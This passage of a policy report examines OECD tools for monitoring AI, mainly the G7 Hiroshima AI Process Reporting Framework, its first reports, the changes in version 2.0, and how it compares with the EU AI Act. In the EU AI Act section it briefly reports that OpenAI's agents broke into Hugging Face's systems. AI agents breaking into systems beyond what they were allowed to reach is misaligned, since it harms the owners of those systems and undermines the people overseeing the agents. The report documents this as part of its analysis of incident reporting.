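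The OECD's common reporting framework, published in February 2025, could produce better data. Its 29 criteria for describing an incident cover, among other things, the type and severity of the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. If regulators in Canada and Japan recorded the same details, they could combine their cases and look for systems that had failed in both countries. They could also include incidents that companies had reported in confidence and journalists had never heard about.

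The framework gives countries a common form for reporting incidents, but each government decides who, if anyone, must use it. If one country required companies to report serious incidents and another made reporting voluntary, the first would record more cases even if its AI systems were safer. Their numbers would be comparable only if they also had similar rules on who must report.

### The AI Capability Indicators

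The OECD (2025) released its AI Capability Indicators as a beta, a trial version open to correction, after five years of work by more than 50 experts. The indicators compare AI with people in nine areas: language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, critical thinking (including about one's own thinking), learning and memory, vision, handling objects, and robotics. Each area has a five-level scale, and the top level represents full human ability. The experts also drafted an indicator of consciousness, which the OECD left out of the beta.

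The scales are more useful to a ministry of education than a list of test results. An official learns very little from a model's score of 88% on a reasoning test, but can compare a description of what AI can and can't do at a given level with the skills that a job requires. The OECD has proposed a method for making this comparison, to study how AI may change the demand for skills.

The beta ratings are out of date. They put the AI of late 2024 mostly at levels 2 and 3, and models have improved a great deal since then, especially at solving problems and carrying out long tasks as agents. The tests behind such ratings also become less useful over time. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) describes benchmarks on which AI systems now score too highly to be told apart, and evaluation tools that are hard to keep relevant. The five-level scales may remain useful for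 longer than any single test because they describe abilities in general terms, but a government planning its schools or labour policy in late 2026 should not use the 2025 ratings as a description of current AI.

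## Company reporting under the G7 Hiroshima AI Process

Since February 2025, the OECD has run the Reporting Framework, a questionnaire in which organisations publicly describe how they manage the risks of advanced AI. The OECD depends on these self-reports to learn how AI developers try to prevent harm, because its country indicators and press-based incident data give little detail about this.

The link to Recommendation 2.5 is indirect, because 2.5 doesn't require any company to report. The questionnaire follows the G7's Code of Conduct, a voluntary list of 11 actions for AI developers. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the Code builds on the OECD's principles, and the G7 asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring the Code's use. Clause (b) of 2.5 comes closest to providing a basis for the reporting, because it asks governments to encourage international initiatives,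 which they do when they urge companies to report.

### From the Code of Conduct to the Reporting Framework

The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in Japan in May 2023, in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. In December its digital ministers adopted a policy package that included guiding principles for everyone involved with advanced AI and the more detailed Code of Conduct. Under the Code, developers should identify and reduce risks, report publicly on their systems, help users recognise AI-generated content and support the development of technical standards. Under clause (c), governments should also promote the development of such standards.

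In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 committed to monitoring the use of the Code with the OECD's help. The OECD tested a draft questionnaire with 20 organisations in ten countries from 19 July to 6 September 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*. The participants included large technology companies, start-ups, universities and firms specialising in AI auditing. The G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) lists the planned improvements, including comparing the questionnaire with existing reporting schemes to avoid duplication and building an online form. The OECD launched the finished version on 7 February 2025, around the time of the AI Action Summit in Paris.

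### What organisations report and what the OECD checks

The first version had 39 questions under seven themes, which the second version keeps:

1. identifying and evaluating risks
2. managing risks and keeping information secure
3. publishing information about what AI systems can and can't do
4. governing the organisation and handling incidents
5. showing users which content comes from AI
6. investing in research on safety and on AI's effects on society
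7. advancing human and global interests, for example by helping people to understand AI

The OECD defines advanced AI systems so broadly that almost any organisation working with AI can take part. OpenAI and Microsoft have reported, but so have RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea.

The location requirement is stricter. To report in January 2026, an organisation had to be based in an OECD country, a GPAI country or an Adherent, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 countries, including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Thailand, that belonged to the Hiroshima Process's Friends Group of supportive governments but whose organisations could not report. Three of the 13 are EU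 members and may qualify through the EU's adherence. The rule also excludes Chinese developers.

Before publishing a report, the OECD checks that the organisation comes from an eligible place, has answered every question and has supplied links that work. It doesn't assess whether the answers are true, but the organisation has to attest that they are accurate to the best of its knowledge, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Organisations that commit to the Code and complete the questionnaire can appear under the "HAIP Brand", named after the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD warns that listing an organisation doesn't mean it endorses the organisation's practices or certifies that they comply with the Code.

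The OECD may remove an organisation from the list for any of four reasons:

- it is not based in an eligible place
- it has not reported for more than a year
- it does not respond in time to a request for further information
- it has acted inconsistently with its report or knowingly supplied inaccurate information

The last ground is potentially the most powerful, but the OECD doesn't check the substance of reports, so a regulator, journalist or employee would probably have to expose the discrepancy. The annual deadline is much easier to apply. SoftBank, Preferred Networks and AI21 Labs all reported in spring 2025 and had not reported again by 19 November 2026, the date of the latest entry in the OECD's list of reports. Even if the OECD enforced the deadline, a company would lose only its listing.

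### The first reports

The OECD published 19 reports in the first round, in spring 2025. Later totals differ because people counted at different times. A report from TELUS Digital in May brought the total to 20, and the OECD analysed those 20 in September. Four more reports by mid-November brought it to 24, the number Bogen and colleagues studied, and a report from Infosys on 29 December brought the total for the year to 25. The OECD has since written that its September analysis covered all 25, which can't be right, because five of them came out after that analysis.

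*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) examined how the 20 organisations dealt with the seven themes. The OECD (2025) said in a press release that many were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, such as adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Some also used AI tools to help understand how their models behaved. According to *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* (Hersey, 2025), the reports varied widely, partly because the questionnaire had little structure, and they emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how companies govern AI.

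The OECD's main conclusion was that leading developers are "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. That may well be true, but the OECD relied on unverified statements from organisations that had chosen to take part. Such statements are much better evidence of what companies want others to know about their safety work than of how well they do it.

There is better support for a more modest benefit to the companies themselves. University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 of the first 19 organisations and described the results in an OECD blog post also called *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. Many companies said that preparing the report, which meant getting departments to agree on terms and responsibilities, was as valuable as publishing it. They had no obvious reason to invent this, although the researchers interviewed only organisations that had finished the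 process.

At a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, the researchers also presented a draft system for scoring the reports. Several participants objected strongly, arguing that scores could discourage companies from reporting and reward them for looking good rather than being open. This objection is fair while nobody verifies the answers, because the best-written report would probably score highest. But Bogen and colleagues pointed out that companies with weak practices also have an interest in avoiding comparison.

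### The Brookings and Center for Democracy and Technology study

Bogen and colleagues read all 24 reports available in late November 2025, surveyed people who work on AI and interviewed some of those who had designed or used the Framework. The survey drew 110 responses, more from researchers than from any other group. The team recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the answers don't represent the AI field as a whole. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, fund Brookings, and one author had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the study came out. But many of the findings are unflattering to large companies, and anyone can check the most important ones against the public reports.

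The reports were hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. A hospital choosing between two suppliers might find that one had described its ethics committee and the other its tests of a single model. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers of AI and six mainly as deployers, which put AI systems to use. Bogen and colleagues list Anthropic's report at 10 pages, OpenAI's at 30 and Microsoft's at 60. A short report can be informative, but these companies had clearly interpreted the questions differently.

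Many answers were also vague. The questions often took the form "Does your organisation do X?" On privacy, for example, companies tended to say they had policies without explaining how they kept personal details out of training data. About a third of the reports relied heavily on links to other documents. Some developers of the largest models gave links instead of answers, although they had the most staff to write reports. The linked pages may also change after a report is published.

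The most serious problem was that the reports were hard to verify. Organisations described safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or test scores that would help an outsider judge whether the evaluations worked. Most also did not clearly separate measures already in use from those they were planning or testing, which makes it hard to hold them to account for those measures. This weakens the claim by G7 ministers in December 2025, a month before the study appeared, that the Framework was reinforcing accountability (G7, 2025).

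### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. Several questions now combine tick boxes with space for explanation. The boxes let readers count how many organisations report a practice, and the explanations give some idea of what the organisations mean by it. This addresses much of the complaint about comparability, and Bogen and colleagues had recommended such a mix.

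The new version also separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. A company that builds a legal search tool on someone else's model no longer has to work through questions about training data it has never seen. The OECD made the form simpler for small firms, added questions about AI agents and linked the Framework to its Catalogue of Tools and Metrics.

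The changes that the OECD (2026) listed at the launch do not include outside audits, and the OECD still publishes reports without verifying them. Requiring every organisation to pay for an audit would drive away many of the small firms that version 2.0 is meant to attract. Bogen and colleagues asked for something that would cost much less. They wanted organisations to state whether anyone independent had audited parts of their report, who did it, when, and what they found. Large developers could easily provide this. Until they do, tick boxes, which take even less effort than writing a vague paragraph, will mainly make claims easier to count.

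### Pledges and reports

By the time of the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete a report. The OECD received 31 reports between June and September 2026 and published them on 2 October. Only about 20 of these came from organisations on the list of pledges, so more than half of those that pledged had not reported by the end of September. The other reports came from organisations not on the list, including Anthropic, NTT and Hitachi.

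Some may only be late. The OECD had encouraged organisations to report by 1 September to be included in its next analysis, but its *Inside AI risk management* (2026) gave a new cut-off date of 15 January 2027. Four more reports arrived in November, all from organisations that were not on the May list.

Nine of the 31 reports came from France, which held the G7 presidency and had supplied none in 2025. Seven came from Japan, the same number as in the first round. A presidency can evidently bring in companies from its own country, but it is less clear whether they will keep reporting once another country takes over.

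OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere have reported under version 2.0. Google, which reported in 2025, appears to have done so again. Amazon, which also reported in 2025, and Mistral AI, which had never reported, both pledged to report but were not on the OECD's list by 19 November. Meta and xAI are not among the companies that pledged or reported in either year. The Framework covers several of the leading American developers, but any conclusion about "AI developers" as a group leaves out some important ones, as well as all of China's.

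### What the new reports contain on AI agents

AI agents are systems that can carry out a series of actions, such as searching files, sending messages or changing code, with limited human involvement. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy them. Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 described how they address agents when managing risk over a system's lifetime.

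Only eight of the 26 (31%) described assessing the whole system, which includes the underlying model, the tools an agent can use, the data and memory it can reach, the other systems it connects to and the work it supports. A test of the model alone would not show that the same model is far more dangerous with access to a company's payment system than in a chat window.

The other 18 may assess the whole system without having described it. But version 2.0 includes a direct question about the risks of agents, so leaving this out is stronger evidence that they don't than it would have been in 2025. Size does not fully explain the difference, because one of the eight is a micro-enterprise (fewer than ten employees) that checks what each AI tool can connect to and what it could do without human action.

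These are the most useful figures to come out of the Framework so far. They show a specific weakness that a government or a customer could ask about, and the OECD could obtain them because it had asked every organisation the same questions. However, they measure only what organisations wrote, and a company that described a thorough assessment may have carried it out badly.

### Comparison with the EU AI Act

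The EU AI Act sets legal requirements in some of the same areas. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and developers of the most capable ones must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out ways to meet these duties.

| | Reporting Framework | EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models |
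|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding on developers that offer models in the EU |
| Who sees the information | Anyone | Mainly regulators |
| Checks on substance | None by the OECD | The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate models |
| Possible penalty | Removal from a list | Fines |

A company that already complies with the EU rules can reuse much of that work in its Hiroshima Process report. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 of the reporting framework with the EU rules in June 2026 and found that 80% of the questions concern matters that both cover. Of these, 58%, or a little under half of all the questions, align strongly or partly with the EU requirements, according to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* (2026). However, the OECD states that taking part in the reporting does not amount to compliance with any other framework.

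The Framework's main advantage is that its reports are public. EU regulators can find out more, but customers and researchers may never see what they find. However, an annual public report is a poor substitute for a duty to notify someone of incidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Officials in California decided that the same incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

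EU law also has gaps. GovAI points out that it doesn't require an independent outside investigation of an incident. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The Framework can't fill these gaps because it lets companies decide what to disclose.

### The G7's plans

In their declaration of 29 May 2026, G7 digital ministers commended the revised version of the Framework and pointed to "significantly broader private sector engagement" (G7, 2026). At that point, version 2.0 had pledges but no published reports. The ministers also planned talks involving the OECD on making methods of assessing AI risk easier to compare.

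The G7 digital ministers met again online on 20 October to discuss the security of the most advanced models. The French chair's statement called for G7 members to co-ordinate how they identify and share information about risks and incidents, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report based on the government's provisional translation. The statement listed existing work that the G7 could use, including the Reporting Framework, the OECD's Working Party on AI Governance, technical standards bodies and an international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI. All of this would depend on voluntary co-operation with developers. The statement also raised the possibility of a high-level group to co-ordinate the G7's response to serious and fast-moving developments in AI, but the ministers did not decide to create one.
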